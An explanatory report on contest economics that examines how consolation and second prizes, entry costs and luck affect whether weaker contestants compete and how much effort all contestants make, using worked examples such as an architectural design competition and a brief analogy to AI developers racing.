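# Consolation prizes and the entry of weaker contestants

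## Why do weaker contestants stay out when the winner takes everything?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which participants spend effort or money to win a prize and the losers do not get back what they spent. Examples include elections, lawsuits, patent races, promotions within a firm and road races. Economists have analysed contests with a shared set of models since Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger wrote about lobbying in the 1960s and 1970s. In many of these models, when the winner takes the whole prize, those who expect to lose stay out and only a few strong competitors enter. A consolation prize, meaning a payment reserved for those who compete and do not come first, can bring some of the others back. It usually also gives each contestant less reason to try hard, because the gap between winning and coming second is smaller.

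A similar question arises with advanced AI, where several organisations compete to build the most capable models and some people want the winner to share its gains. Would a promise to share draw more developers into the race?

### Entry, effort and equilibrium

Suppose a town invites architectural practices to submit designs for a new library. The practice with the best design wins the commission and the rest get nothing. The prize structure is how the prize money is divided among first, second and lower places, and here it is winner-take-all. Each practice first decides on entry, meaning whether to compete. Effort is whatever it then puts into improving its chance of winning, such as hours of drawing, a scale model or an engineer's advice.

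Entry may itself be expensive. The entry cost is a fixed sum, such as a registration fee, that a practice must pay to compete, however much effort it then makes. In *Contests with endogenous entry* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2014), contestants pay it before they bid for any prize. The outside option is what the practice receives if it stays out, such as the profit on a school extension that the same staff could have designed in those weeks. A €2,000 fee deters an architect from entering as much as €2,000 of forgone profit does.

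Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, defines a contest by its contestants, the efforts open to them, the prize, the cost of each effort, and a rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. A contestant's expected gain is its chance of winning times the prize's value to it, minus the cost of its effort. The efforts form a Nash equilibrium if no contestant could do better by changing its own effort while the others kept theirs the same. A contestant is active if it makes some effort in equilibrium, and inactive if it could compete but does best by making none. A consolation prize might bring inactive contestants back.

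### How much luck decides

Most of the theory uses one of two rules for picking the winner. In the all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain, and nobody gets back what they spent. In the lottery contest, which economists also call a Tullock contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so even a small effort sometimes wins. If one practice spends €60,000 on its design and its only rival spends €40,000, the first wins every time under the all-pay rule and six times in ten under the lottery rule.

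The two rules belong to one family. In *Competition amongst Contests*, Azmat and Möller raise each contestant's effort to a power *r* before working out the shares. At *r* = 0 effort makes no difference, at *r* = 1 the result is the lottery contest, and as *r* grows without limit the family approaches the all-pay auction. (With *r* = 2, the practice that spends €60,000 wins about 69% of the time.) They place chess near the effort end and poker near the luck end. Road races also vary, with past performance predicting the winner in 43% of their 5-kilometre races but only 20% of their marathons. An architectural competition presumably lies somewhere in between, since a practice cannot fully predict the jury's tastes, however much work it does.

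### Three contestants and one prize

Suppose three practices are considering the library commission, which would bring the strongest a profit of €100,000, the middle one €80,000 and the weakest €50,000. In units of €100,000, they value the prize at 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and each knows what it is worth to the others. A practice can also be weaker because its effort costs more. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a contestant with a higher cost of effort behaves exactly like one with a lower valuation. A practice that needs twice the money to produce a design of the same quality is in the position of one that values the commission half as much.

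In the all-pay auction, no fixed set of efforts can be an equilibrium. If the middle practice were sure to spend 0.3, the strongest would spend slightly more. The middle practice would then do better to spend nothing, so the strongest could cut its own spending to almost nothing, which would give the middle practice a reason to spend again. Each has to be unpredictable to the other, so in equilibrium both choose their spending at random, with definite probabilities.

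The middle practice would never spend more than 0.8, since that is all the commission is worth to it. The strongest could therefore win for certain by spending slightly more than 0.8, keeping about 0.2. Its expected gain in equilibrium is also 0.2, but it spends less effort on average, because it picks its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.40. The middle practice spends nothing one time in five and otherwise picks from the same range, so its average is four-fifths of 0.40, or 0.32.

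These odds are stable because they give neither practice a reason to prefer one amount to another. When the middle practice spends *x*, it beats the strongest with probability *x*/0.8. The prize is worth 0.8 to it, so its expected winnings equal its spending and its expected gain is zero at every amount in the range. When the strongest spends *x*, it beats the middle practice with probability 0.2 + *x*. The prize is worth 1 to it, so its expected gain after subtracting *x* is always 0.2. On average, the strongest would win 60% of the time and the middle practice 40%.

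The weakest practice, which values the commission at 0.5, would lose by making any effort. An effort of 0.40, for example, would beat the strongest practice half the time and the middle one 60% of the time, but both together only 30% of the time. A 30% chance of a prize worth 0.5 is worth 0.15, well below the 0.40 of effort. Even if the weakest had only the strongest to beat, each 0.10 of effort would raise its chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.10 to a practice that values the commission at 0.8, as the middle one does, but only about 0.06 to the weakest. The strongest practice competes hard enough that the middle one can only break even, so the weakest makes no effort and gains nothing. It would do the same if it valued the commission at 0.79.

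Hillman and Riley (1989) first worked out this equilibrium in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*. They used it to explain why so few compete for political favours and why lobbyists spend so little relative to what is at stake.

The result depends on a strict ranking of the contestants. If the weakest practice also valued the commission at 0.8, Baye and colleagues show that there would be infinitely many equilibria, and all three practices would compete in some of them. The extra competitor would still have an expected gain of zero. Earlier work had claimed that only two ever compete.

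A more serious limit is that complete withdrawal depends on contestants knowing who is strong. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, studied an all-pay auction between two contestants who know their own valuations but only the probabilities of their rival's possible valuations. Everyone who values the prize at all spends something. If one of two evenly matched contestants becomes slightly stronger, both spend more on average, whereas with full knowledge the weaker one would spend less. However, as the gap grows without limit, the weaker contestant's average spending falls towards zero. Architects who know one another's portfolios are closer to having full knowledge than strangers bidding for a contract abroad.

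### The same contestants with luck

Under the lottery rule, the weakest practice competes, but only just. The first euro it spends gives it a chance of winning equal to one euro divided by the others' total effort. Spending that euro is worthwhile only if the practice values the commission at more than that total. By Corchón's formulas, the total is 0.444 when only the strongest and middle practices compete. The weakest values the commission at 0.5, so it enters and spends about 0.03; at a valuation of 0.44, it would have stayed out. The table compares the two rules, using figures calculated from the formulas in Baye and colleagues and in Corchón.

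| Value of the prize to the contestant | All-pay auction: average effort | All-pay auction: chance of winning | All-pay auction: expected gain | Lottery contest: effort | Lottery contest: chance of winning | Lottery contest: expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.249 | 53% | 0.280 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 40% | 0 | 0.194 | 41% | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.028 | 6% | 0.002 |
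| Total effort | 0.72 | | | 0.471 | | |

Luck helps the weakest practice less than its 6% chance of winning suggests. After spending about €2,800, the practice has an expected net gain of only about €170, so a registration fee of €200 would keep it from entering. In the all-pay auction, even the middle practice has no expected gain to cover a fee. Kirkegaard also cites a proof by José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm that, between two contestants, there is an equilibrium with the same average spending as in the all-pay auction whenever *r* is 2 or more. A contest can therefore leave a fair amount to chance and still discourage the weaker side as strongly as the all-pay auction, which leaves nothing to chance.

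### Number of contestants, effort of each, total effort

"More competition" can mean more active contestants, more effort from each, or more total effort, and these can move in different directions. When the weakest practice joins the other two in the lottery contest, total effort rises from 0.444 to 0.471. The strongest practice's effort rises slightly, from 0.247 to 0.249, while the middle practice's falls slightly, from 0.198 to 0.194. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) shows that, in general, an additional contestant in a lottery contest raises total effort and lowers everyone else's chance of winning, but may raise or lower any one contestant's effort.

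By Corchón's formulas, two identical contestants who value the prize at 1 spend 0.25 each, or 0.50 together, and ten spend 0.09 each, or 0.90 together. Each contestant's expected gain falls much faster than their spending, from 0.25 to 0.01, and this eventually stops further entry. If contestants keep arriving until competing pays no better than the outside option, a lottery contest for €100,000 attracts five contestants when the outside option is worth €4,000 and ten when it is worth €1,000.

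In laboratory experiments, entry changes in the direction this logic predicts, but the results don't fully match the theory. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, found that fewer people entered when the outside option was better. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, found that larger prizes attracted more entrants, but earnings in the contest did not settle at the level of the outside option, as they should in theory.

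More active contestants do not always produce more total effort. In the table, the lottery contest has three active contestants and the all-pay auction has two, yet the all-pay auction draws about 50% more effort. Which rule draws more depends on how unequal the contestants are. Fang's *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (2002) compared the two rules for contestants who value the prize differently. With two contestants, the lottery draws more total effort when the stronger one values the prize at more than about 2.4 times its value to the weaker one, according to Mealem and Nitzan's restatement of Fang's condition in *Contest effort*.

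Some organisers care about how many contestants take part, while others care mainly about the best entry. Azmat and Möller note that big-city marathons rely on the elite runners at the start to sell media rights. Such a race therefore has reason to value participation for its own sake. A town holding a design competition for a single library wants the best design it can get, and gains little from extra entrants who hardly try.

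### Splitting the pot or adding to it

An organiser can fund a consolation prize in two ways, and the term covers both. Suppose the town has €100,000 for cash prizes. It can flatten the prize structure, which means moving part of a fixed pot from first place to lower places, and pay €70,000 to the winner and €30,000 to the runner-up. Or it can keep first prize at €100,000 and find another €30,000 for second place.

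Both arrangements make second place worth having, even for a practice with little hope of beating the strongest. Under winner-take-all, a practice that moves up from second place to first gains €100,000. It gains €40,000 after the split and €70,000 after the addition, so the split weakens the incentive to come first more, but the addition needs someone to supply the extra money. Azmat and Möller, like much of the literature on prize structures, hold the budget fixed, so every euro for second place comes out of another prize. From here on, a consolation prize is money taken from first prize unless stated otherwise. Under both arrangements, only practices that compete can receive a consolation prize. Also paying practices that never submitted a design would raise the outside option.

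## How does a second prize keep a weaker contestant competing?

With a second prize, a weak practice can lose to one rival and still collect some money. The stronger practices also put in less effort, so it takes less effort to compete with them. These effects are easiest to follow when registration is free, so that a practice decides only whether to do any work, and when every practice knows how strong the others are.

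### Two equal prizes in an all-pay auction

Suppose the town replaces its one large library with two branch libraries, each worth half as much to the architect who designs it. The two practices that spend the most each win one commission. The strongest practice now values a commission at 0.5, the middle one at 0.4 and the weakest at 0.25.

When there was one library, the weakest practice made no effort, but it does compete for a branch. If it stayed out, the other two would each be sure of a commission and would have no reason to make an effort. The weakest practice would then win a branch with very little effort, so staying out cannot be its best choice.

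The same reasoning applies to any number of equal prizes. If there are only as many competitors as prizes, nobody has to try, so another contestant could win a prize with very little effort. Clark and Riis (1998) analysed this kind of contest in *Competition over More Than One Prize*, and Siegel (2008) extended the analysis to a much wider class in *All-Pay Contests*. When *m* equal prizes are on offer and no two contestants value them equally, exactly *m* + 1 compete, so one prize attracts two contestants and two prizes attract three.

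Siegel also found that each contestant's expected gain is the difference between its own valuation and that of contestant *m* + 1 in the ranking, or zero if the difference is negative. Here that contestant is the weakest practice, which would never spend more than 0.25 on a branch. Either of the others could secure a branch by spending slightly more than 0.25, which would leave the strongest with about 0.25 and the middle one with about 0.15. Those are their expected gains in equilibrium, and the weakest practice's is zero. A fourth practice that valued a branch at 0.2 would stay out, just as the weakest did when there was one library.

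The table compares the two arrangements. The figures for the branches are an original calculation from this model.

| Practice | One library: average effort | One library: expected gain | Two branches: average effort | Two branches: chance of a branch | Two branches: expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.183 | 87% | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.320 | 0 | 0.152 | 75% | 0.15 |
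| Weakest | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 38% | 0 |
| Total effort | 0.720 | | 0.430 | | |

As before, the practices choose their efforts at random. The strongest always spends between 0.05 and 0.25, and the middle one spends anything up to 0.25. The weakest spends nothing three-eighths of the time and otherwise spends up to 0.25. It breaks even at every amount in that range. For example, an effort of 0.05 never beats the strongest practice but beats the middle one a fifth of the time, and a 20% chance of a branch worth 0.25 is worth 0.05, the same as the effort. This is the only equilibrium. Clark and Riis had claimed this, but Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one.

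Splitting the commission brings in the weakest practice but cuts total effort by 40%, mostly because it halves what each practice can win. If the town built two full-sized libraries instead, every amount in the branch calculation would double. Total effort would be 0.86, more than the 0.72 that one library attracts, but the town would have to pay for the second library. The strongest practice would spend 0.37 on average, compared with 0.40 for the single library, and the middle one 0.30, compared with 0.32. So the two stronger practices would spend slightly less even though first prize stays the same, and all the extra effort would come from the weakest practice, which stays out when there is only one library.

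An additional prize helps the contestants who were already competing, because the rival they must outspend to be sure of a prize is now a weaker one. Siegel points out that making the existing prizes more valuable can harm those contestants if it gives that rival more reason to spend. If the weakest practice valued a branch at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the strongest practice's expected gain would fall from 0.25 to 0.15 and the middle one's from 0.15 to 0.05.

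The count of *m* + 1 depends on a clear ranking, in which a weaker contestant is at a disadvantage at every level of effort. In Siegel's example, three firms lobby for one monopoly. Two have better lobbyists, but the third has a reputation that lets it gain a small amount of influence very cheaply. All three then spend money, although there is only one prize. A small practice that had already surveyed the library site might be in the same position, since it could submit a passable design with little extra work. *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry* (2025) reports a laboratory test of such contests in which the weakest contestants took part even more than the theory predicts.

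### A second prize in a lottery contest

When luck plays a part, the two prizes are awarded in two draws. The first works as it does with a single prize. The winner then drops out, and each remaining practice's chance of second prize equals its share of the remaining practices' total effort. Economists call this a nested lottery contest. It is less artificial than it sounds, because a lottery contest is equivalent to one in which a jury ranks the designs by quality and quality depends on both effort and luck, as Giebe and Gürtler (2024) note in *Player strength and effort in contests*. The model was widely used before anyone formally proved that it has an equilibrium. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *On equilibrium uniqueness in generalized multi-prize nested lottery contests*, date that proof to 2022 and show that the equilibrium is unique when the contestants are identical.

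This example is an original calculation with the model. Two equally strong practices, the leaders, compete with a weaker one for prize money totalling 1. Second prize is a share *s* of the total and first prize is the rest, 1 − *s*. A unit of effort costs each leader 1 and the weaker practice *c*.

Suppose first that the weaker practice stays out. Each leader is then sure of at least *s*, so the two compete only for the difference between the prizes, 1 − 2*s*. In a lottery contest, two identical contestants each exert effort equal to a quarter of what they are competing for, so each leader's effort is *x* = (1 − 2*s*)/4.

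If the weaker practice makes a very small effort *e*, its chance of first prize is about *e*/2*x*, because the leaders' efforts add up to 2*x*. A leader almost certainly wins the first draw, leaving only the other leader's effort *x*, so the weaker practice's chance of second prize is about *e*/*x*, twice its chance of first. Multiplying each chance by the size of the prize gives expected winnings of (1 − *s*)*e*/2*x* + *se*/*x*, which simplifies to (1 + *s*)*e*/2*x*.

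The effort costs the weaker practice *ce*, so competing pays if *c* is less than (1 + *s*)/2*x*. Putting in the leaders' effort gives the condition

*c* < 2(1 + *s*)/(1 − 2*s*).

Larger efforts earn less per unit than the smallest ones, so if the condition fails, no amount of effort is worthwhile.

Without a second prize, the weaker practice competes only if its costs are less than twice the leaders'. A second prize of 10% of the pot raises that limit to 2.75 times, and one of 20% raises it to 4 times. As *s*, the second prize's share of the pot, approaches one half, the limit grows without bound. Two leaders on their own would then have almost nothing to compete for, as with the two branch libraries, so even a very weak practice would find it worthwhile to challenge them.

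For example, a weaker practice whose costs are three times the leaders' stays out under winner-take-all but competes when second prize is 20% of the pot. The table shows effort in both cases, and in a third case where the town pays the second prize but bars the weaker practice.

| Arrangement, with *c* = 3 | Effort of each leader | Effort of the weaker practice | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
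| 80% and 20%, weaker practice barred | 0.150 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 80% and 20%, open to all | 0.168 | 0.019 | 0.354 |

The number of active contestants rises from two to three, but total effort falls by 29%. Spending falls less, from 0.50 to 0.39, because the weaker practice pays three times as much for each unit of effort.

If the pot is €100,000, the weaker practice spends about €5,600 for a 5% chance of the €80,000 first prize and a 9% chance of the €20,000 second prize. Its expected gain is only about €500. The leaders benefit much more, even though the town introduced the second prize to help the weaker practice. Each leader expects to gain about €30,000, compared with €25,000 under winner-take-all.

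### Why the leaders relax

The 80–20 split narrows the gap between first and second prize from €100,000 to €60,000. If the two leaders were the only contestants, each would cut its effort by the same 40%, from 0.25 to 0.15.

The weaker practice's entry reverses a little of this drop in effort. A leader can now come last and receive nothing, so each leader raises its effort from 0.15 to 0.168. In this example, then, the leaders work less hard after a second prize is introduced because the gap between the prizes is smaller, not because they face more competition.

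The leaders' lower spending is also a large part of why the weaker practice competes. If they kept spending 0.25 each, a second prize of 20% would attract a practice with costs up to 2.4 times theirs. If they cut their spending to 0.15 each but the town reserved the second prize for the two of them, the limit would be about 2.7 times. When the leaders spend less and the second prize is open to everyone, the limit rises to 4 times. A practice with costs three times the leaders' therefore competes only if both changes happen.

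Paying for the second prize with new money reduces the loss of effort in this case but does not prevent it. Suppose the town keeps the first prize at €100,000 and adds a second prize of €25,000. The ratio between the prizes is the same as in the 80–20 split, so each contestant's effort is 1.25 times what it was under that split. Each leader's effort is then 0.21 and total effort is 0.44, still less than the 0.50 the town would get without spending the extra €25,000.

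A large enough second prize can lead the stronger contestants to cut their effort so much that the weaker contestant tries harder than they do. Giebe and Gürtler studied contests with luck in which a stronger contestant tends to produce a better result from the same effort. The stronger contestants try harder when only first place wins a prize, but the weaker ones try harder when everyone except the last receives the same prize, because a strong contestant is unlikely to come last whatever it does.

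The lottery example follows this pattern if the pot is split into two equal prizes of €50,000. Each leader then spends about €11,000 and the weaker practice about €14,000, but the weaker practice has higher costs, so it still makes less than half as much effort as a leader. In the all-pay auction for the two branches, by contrast, the strongest practice spent the most. Giebe and Gürtler suggest that an equal prize for everyone but the last may suit a firm whose staff handle sensitive data, where one careless worker can do a lot of damage. It would be much less suitable for a town that wants the best possible library.

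### Two unequal prizes in an all-pay auction

Economists have found all-pay auctions much harder to solve when the prizes are unequal, because contestants then care which prize they win as well as whether they win one. A contestant may aim for second place at one level of effort and first place at another.

Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions with Two Heterogeneous Prizes*, solved the case of two equally strong contestants and a third that differs from them. Applied to the two leaders and the weaker practice, their result has a simple logic. If the leaders have the contest to themselves, each is sure of second prize, and they choose their efforts evenly at random between zero and the gap between the prizes, 1 − 2*s*. The weaker practice could try to break in at the top or at the bottom:

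- It could match the leaders' highest effort, 1 − 2*s*, and be sure of first prize. That pays if *c* is less than (1 − *s*)/(1 − 2*s*).
- It could make a very small effort and hope that one of the leaders happens to make an even smaller one. With two leaders to beat, and only one of them needing to slip, that pays if *c* is less than 2*s*/(1 − 2*s*).

If neither pays, the weaker practice stays out. The table compares the resulting limits on its costs with those in the lottery contest.

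| Second prize as a share of the pot | All-pay auction: weaker practice competes if its costs are below | Lottery contest: weaker practice competes if its costs are below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the leaders' | 2 times the leaders' |
| 10% | 1.13 times | 2.75 times |
| 20% | 1.33 times | 4 times |
| 30% | 1.75 times | 6.5 times |
| 40% | 4 times | 14 times |

A 20% second prize brings the practice whose costs are three times the leaders' into the lottery contest, but not into the all-pay auction. In the auction, the town would pay the second prize to a leader that was competing anyway, and the two leaders' total effort would fall from 1 to 0.6. Two prizes do not guarantee three active contestants when the prizes are unequal.

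That practice would compete only if second prize exceeded 37.5% of the pot, by which point the leaders' total effort would have fallen by three-quarters. In the lottery contest, the same practice starts to compete once second prize exceeds 12.5%, when the leaders' effort has fallen by only a quarter. A small consolation prize is therefore much more useful to an organiser when luck already gives the weaker side some chance of winning.

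These limits assume two equally strong leaders, which is the hardest case for a newcomer. In *Asymmetric all-pay contests with heterogeneous prizes*, Xiao (2016) let costs differ between contestants. The prizes rise either by a constant ratio or by steps that do not shrink towards the top. The 2013 US Open tennis tournament came close to a constant ratio, paying $2.6 million to the winner, $1.3 million to the runner-up and $650,000 to each losing semi-finalist. Here too, at most *m* + 1 contestants compete for *m* prizes.

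In one of Xiao's examples, the prizes are 4 and 1, again an 80–20 split, and a unit of performance costs the three contestants 4, 6 and 7. The weakest contestant's costs are 1.75 times the strongest's, but it still competes because its costs are only slightly higher than the middle contestant's. From strongest to weakest, the expected gains are about 1.7, 0.6 and zero. If first place took the whole pot of 5, the strongest would still gain about 1.7 and the other two would gain nothing, so nearly all the benefit of the second prize goes to the middle contestant.

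The weakest contestant in this example makes no effort more than half the time. Otherwise it makes either a very low effort, which sometimes wins second prize, or a fairly high one, which has a reasonable chance of winning first. It avoids the middle range because the other two compete so hard there that its winnings would not, on average, justify the effort. An organiser who saw it make no effort in a single contest might conclude that the second prize had failed to attract anyone, even though the same contestant would compete hard on another occasion. Xiao (2018), in *Equilibrium analysis of the all-pay contest with two nonidentical prizes*, later solved the contest for any two unequal prizes and three or more contestants with different costs.

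The effect on effort also depends on whether one contestant is much stronger than the rest. When one is almost certain to come first, the others have little to compete for under winner-take-all, and a second prize gives them something to compete for among themselves. *Incentive effects of second prizes* (Szymanski and Valletti, 2004) shows that in a contest between one very strong contestant and two others, offering a second prize can produce the most effort. The earlier examples show large losses of effort partly because they have two equal leaders, who would have competed hard against each other for a single prize.

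The contestants so far have all valued the two prizes in the same proportion, but Cohen and colleagues also consider contestants who don't. In their example, employees compete for two management jobs, a better-paid one at headquarters in New York and another at a branch in Tel Aviv. An Israeli candidate might want the New York job slightly less than two American rivals do, but want the Tel Aviv job far more. If the Americans care little about Tel Aviv, their effort to win the New York job uses up everything they could gain from it, and the Israeli candidate can be the only one with a positive expected gain. A second prize that matters much more to the weaker contestant than to the leaders can therefore draw the weaker contestant in without giving the leaders much reason to reduce their effort.

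## How many more contestants does a consolation prize bring in when entry is costly?

In the earlier examples of second prizes, registration was free. Suppose the town now offers €100,000 in cash prizes and requires a site survey and a scale model, which together cost each practice €5,000. In thousands of euros, the pot is 100 and the entry cost is 5.

### Equally strong practices in a lottery contest

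Suppose the practices are equally strong and register one after another, each seeing how many have already registered. They then compete in a lottery contest. Fu and colleagues study similar contests, but the figures here are this report's own calculations.

Under winner-take-all, each of *n* practices spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*² on effort and gains 100/*n*² before the entry cost. Four practices gain 6.25 each, which covers the entry cost of 5. A fifth would lower each practice's gain to 4, so it stays out. The four spend 18.75 each, or 75 together.

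Now suppose the town keeps 70 for first prize and shares the other 30 equally among all entrants, including the winner. A practice receives its share however little effort it makes, so the practices compete only for the 70. Each gains 30/*n* + 70/*n*², which is 5.71 with seven entrants and 4.84 with eight. Seven therefore enter, spending 8.57 each on effort, or 60 in total. A practice that registered and made no effort would lose money, because a seventh of 30 is 4.29, less than the entry cost.

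If the town pays the 30 to the runner-up instead, only five practices enter. The table also includes an even split between first and second place.

| Use of the pot | Entrants | Effort of each | Total effort | Gain of each, after the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to the winner | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 1.25 |
| 70 to the winner, 30 to the runner-up | 5 | 14.50 | 72.5 | 0.50 |
| 50 to the winner, 50 to the runner-up | 5 | 13.50 | 67.5 | 1.50 |
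| 70 to the winner, 30 shared by all entrants | 7 | 8.57 | 60 | 0.71 |

The equal share brings in three more practices, compared with one for a second prize of the same size, because practices use up part of the second prize's value by spending money to win it, but have no need to compete for an equal share. Identical practices split what is left of the pot after their spending, so each gains 100 minus total effort, divided by *n*. As long as the town pays out the whole pot, a new prize structure can attract more entrants only by making them spend less. With five entrants, total effort would be 80 under winner-take-all, 72.5 with the second prize and 56 with the equal share.

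The pot also limits the number of entrants. A pot of 100 can cover the entry costs of at most 20 practices, and only if the town splits all of it equally, which leaves no practice with a reason to make an effort.

### Contestants who know how good they are

In some contests, contestants have already done the work when the organiser announces the prizes. A photographer who hears of a travel photography competition has usually taken the picture, and decides only whether to submit it. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, analyse contests of this kind. Contestants know the quality of their own entry but only the range and likelihood of the others' qualities, and they decide only whether to enter, given the entry cost. The model also suits people who always do their best once they enter. Ghosh and Kleinberg cite a field experiment on Google Answers, where users paid for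 answers to their questions, in which the size of the prize affected participation but not quality.

If entry costs everyone the same, contestants above a certain quality cut-off enter and the rest stay out. The worst entrant, who is exactly at the cut-off, just breaks even. Better entrants expect to win more for the same cost, so they would enter anyway. To increase entry, an organiser therefore has to make the contest more attractive to the worst entrant.

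The worst entrant loses to every other entrant. It wins a prize only if there are more prizes than other entrants. With a pot *V* divided into *j* equal prizes and an entry cost *c*, it breaks even when

(*V*/*j*) × Pr(fewer than *j* others enter) = *c*.

If there are *n* potential contestants and each has a probability *p* of being good enough to enter, the number of others who enter follows a binomial distribution. The best number of prizes is the *j* that maximises

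(1/*j*) × Σ C(*n* − 1, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to *j* − 1,

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the other contestants. A larger *j* makes each prize smaller but gives the worst entrant a better chance of winning one. Since *p* itself depends on the prizes, the organiser has to find the pair of *j* and *p* that also satisfies the break-even condition.

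Equal prizes attract more contestants than unequal ones because any prize structure can be split into sets of equal prizes. Prizes of 50, 30 and 20, for example, are the same as one prize of 20, two of 10 and three of 20, all awarded by the same ranking. A euro in one of these sets is usually worth more to the worst entrant than a euro in the others. Putting all the money into that set makes entry more attractive to that contestant and leaves only equal prizes. Few organisers go that far, and the 2014 *National Geographic* photography contest awarded three unequal top prizes and seven identical merit prizes.

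For a pot of 100, an entry cost of 5 and a very large pool of photographers, the formula gives 18 prizes of about 5.56 each, and about 12.8 photographers enter on average. Under winner-take-all, the worst entrant wins only if nobody else enters, and breaks even if the chance of that is 5%. This happens when the average number of entrants is 3. So the best set of equal prizes brings in more than four times as many people as a single prize.

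Twenty prizes of 5 would bring in nobody, because each prize would only just cover the entry cost and an entrant could always miss out. With 18 prizes of 5.56, the worst entrant wins one 90% of the time, and the extra 0.56 makes up for the 10% chance of winning nothing.

Ghosh and Kleinberg show that winner-take-all never attracts the most entrants when the pot is more than about 2.72 times the entry cost. With a pot of 100, a single prize could be the best choice only if entry cost at least 37. As the pot *V* grows relative to the entry cost *c*, the average number of entrants gets proportionally closer to *V*/*c*, the largest number whose costs the pot could cover.

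This wider entry leaves the strongest contestants worse off. Under winner-take-all, the organiser pays 95 on average, because 5% of the time nobody enters, and the entrants spend 15 on entry, so together they gain 80. With 18 prizes, the organiser pays only about 70, because some prizes go unclaimed, and entry costs rise to 64, so the entrants together gain about 6. In the earlier examples, the leaders benefited from a second prize because they could cut their effort. Photographers whose pictures already exist have no effort to cut, so the best of them lose most of the first prize.

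The extra entrants are also all weaker than those who would have entered for a single prize. They improve the best entry only in the 5% of cases where a single prize would have attracted nobody. Ghosh and Kleinberg assume that more entries never make the organiser worse off, which ignores the time it takes to judge them.

When entry costs differ between contestants, there is no longer a cut-off in ability above which everyone enters. A very good photographer may stay out because printing the picture is expensive for her, while a mediocre one with a cheap printer enters. No single prize structure is then best for every purpose. But Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that, for an organiser who cares only about the best entry, winner-take-all always achieves at least a third of the expected quality that the best possible prize structure would.

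### Two contests competing for the same contestants

A contestant's outside option is often another contest. Azmat and Möller model two contests with equal prize budgets, whose organisers each try to attract as many participants as they can. The organisers announce their prizes, and then identical contestants choose at the same time which contest to join. Entry is free, but each contestant can join only one contest and doesn't know how many rivals they will face.

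Suppose there are seven contestants and each pot is 100. Each contestant expects the other six to choose between the contests as if by tossing a coin. The table shows a contestant's expected gain from a contest under three prize structures. The figures are original calculations from Azmat and Möller's formulas.

| Prize structure | Effort alone decides | Luck alone decides |
|---|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 1.6 | 28.3 |
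| Four prizes of 25 | 16.4 | 22.9 |
| Five prizes of 20 | 17.8 | 19.6 |

In the effort column, the contest is an all-pay auction. Identical contestants put in so much effort that each one's expected gain is only what the last-placed participant receives. With a single prize, a contestant gains something only if all six others go elsewhere, a 1 in 64 chance. With four prizes, it gains 25 if at most three others join it, a 66% chance, so the flatter contest is far more attractive.

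When luck alone decides, nobody makes any effort, and the participants share the prizes the organiser awards. A lone participant collects 100 in the winner-take-all contest but only 25 in the contest with four prizes, where the other 75 goes unclaimed. Once at least four contestants take part, both contests pay out the whole pot. On average, the single prize is therefore better for participants when fewer than four take part and equally good otherwise.

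Azmat and Möller's formula for the contestants' gains suggests that, when effort decides, both contests would offer five equal prizes. They conclude that both would offer four, because four is the most likely number of participants and each organiser should therefore make fourth prize as large as possible. But a contest with five prizes gives every participant 20 unless six or seven turn up, an average of 17.8, so it would draw contestants away from one with four. Ghosh and Kleinberg's formula also gives five when each contestant enters with probability one half. The correction does not affect the comparison with winner-take-all.

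Most contests combine effort and luck. In general, a contestant does better with steep prizes when there are few rivals and with flat ones when there are many, because many rivals competing for one large prize use up most of its value in effort. This loss grows as effort matters more to the result. Azmat and Möller calculate where the preference switches in contests with only first and second prizes, using an exponent *r* that measures how strongly effort affects the result. Contestants do better with flat prizes once *r* rises above 0.86 with three contestants, or above 0.12 with seven. At 0.12, putting in twice as much effort as a single rival raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50% to only 52%. In a lottery contest, where *r* is 1, the flatter prizes always attract more participants.

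Azmat and Möller suggest that this explains the steep pay scales of investment banks, where a top managing director earned more than 53 times as much as a starting analyst. Promotion in banking may depend heavily on luck, but a single comparison of salaries fits many other explanations, including that banks want analysts to work harder.

The choice of prizes also affects who enters. Another version of the model has three contestants, each equally likely to be able or weak, and effort decides the result. They choose between a contest with a single prize of 100 and one with two prizes of 50. Able contestants choose the single-prize contest with probability 0.61 and weak ones with probability 0.23. On average, 1.27 contestants join the single-prize contest and 1.73 join the two-prize contest. About 72% of those in the single-prize contest are able, compared with about 34% in the two-prize contest.

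A weak contestant gains only when there are no more participants than prizes, so it mainly looks for a contest that is likely to have an unclaimed prize. An able contestant can also gain in a crowded contest by outspending weaker rivals, and this advantage is worth twice as much when the prize is 100 as when it is 50. The two probabilities are the same however large the difference in ability. An organiser who wants many participants should therefore choose different prizes from one who wants strong participants.

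The answers are simple with two identical contests but become much harder when budgets and skills vary more widely. In *Competition among Parallel Contests*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) study contestants who know their own skill and choose only which contest to join. Even with two contests, and even if an organiser knows the other's prizes, finding the exact best reply is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case. They do provide a fast way to find a reply that is nearly as good.

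### When winner-take-all brings in the most entrants

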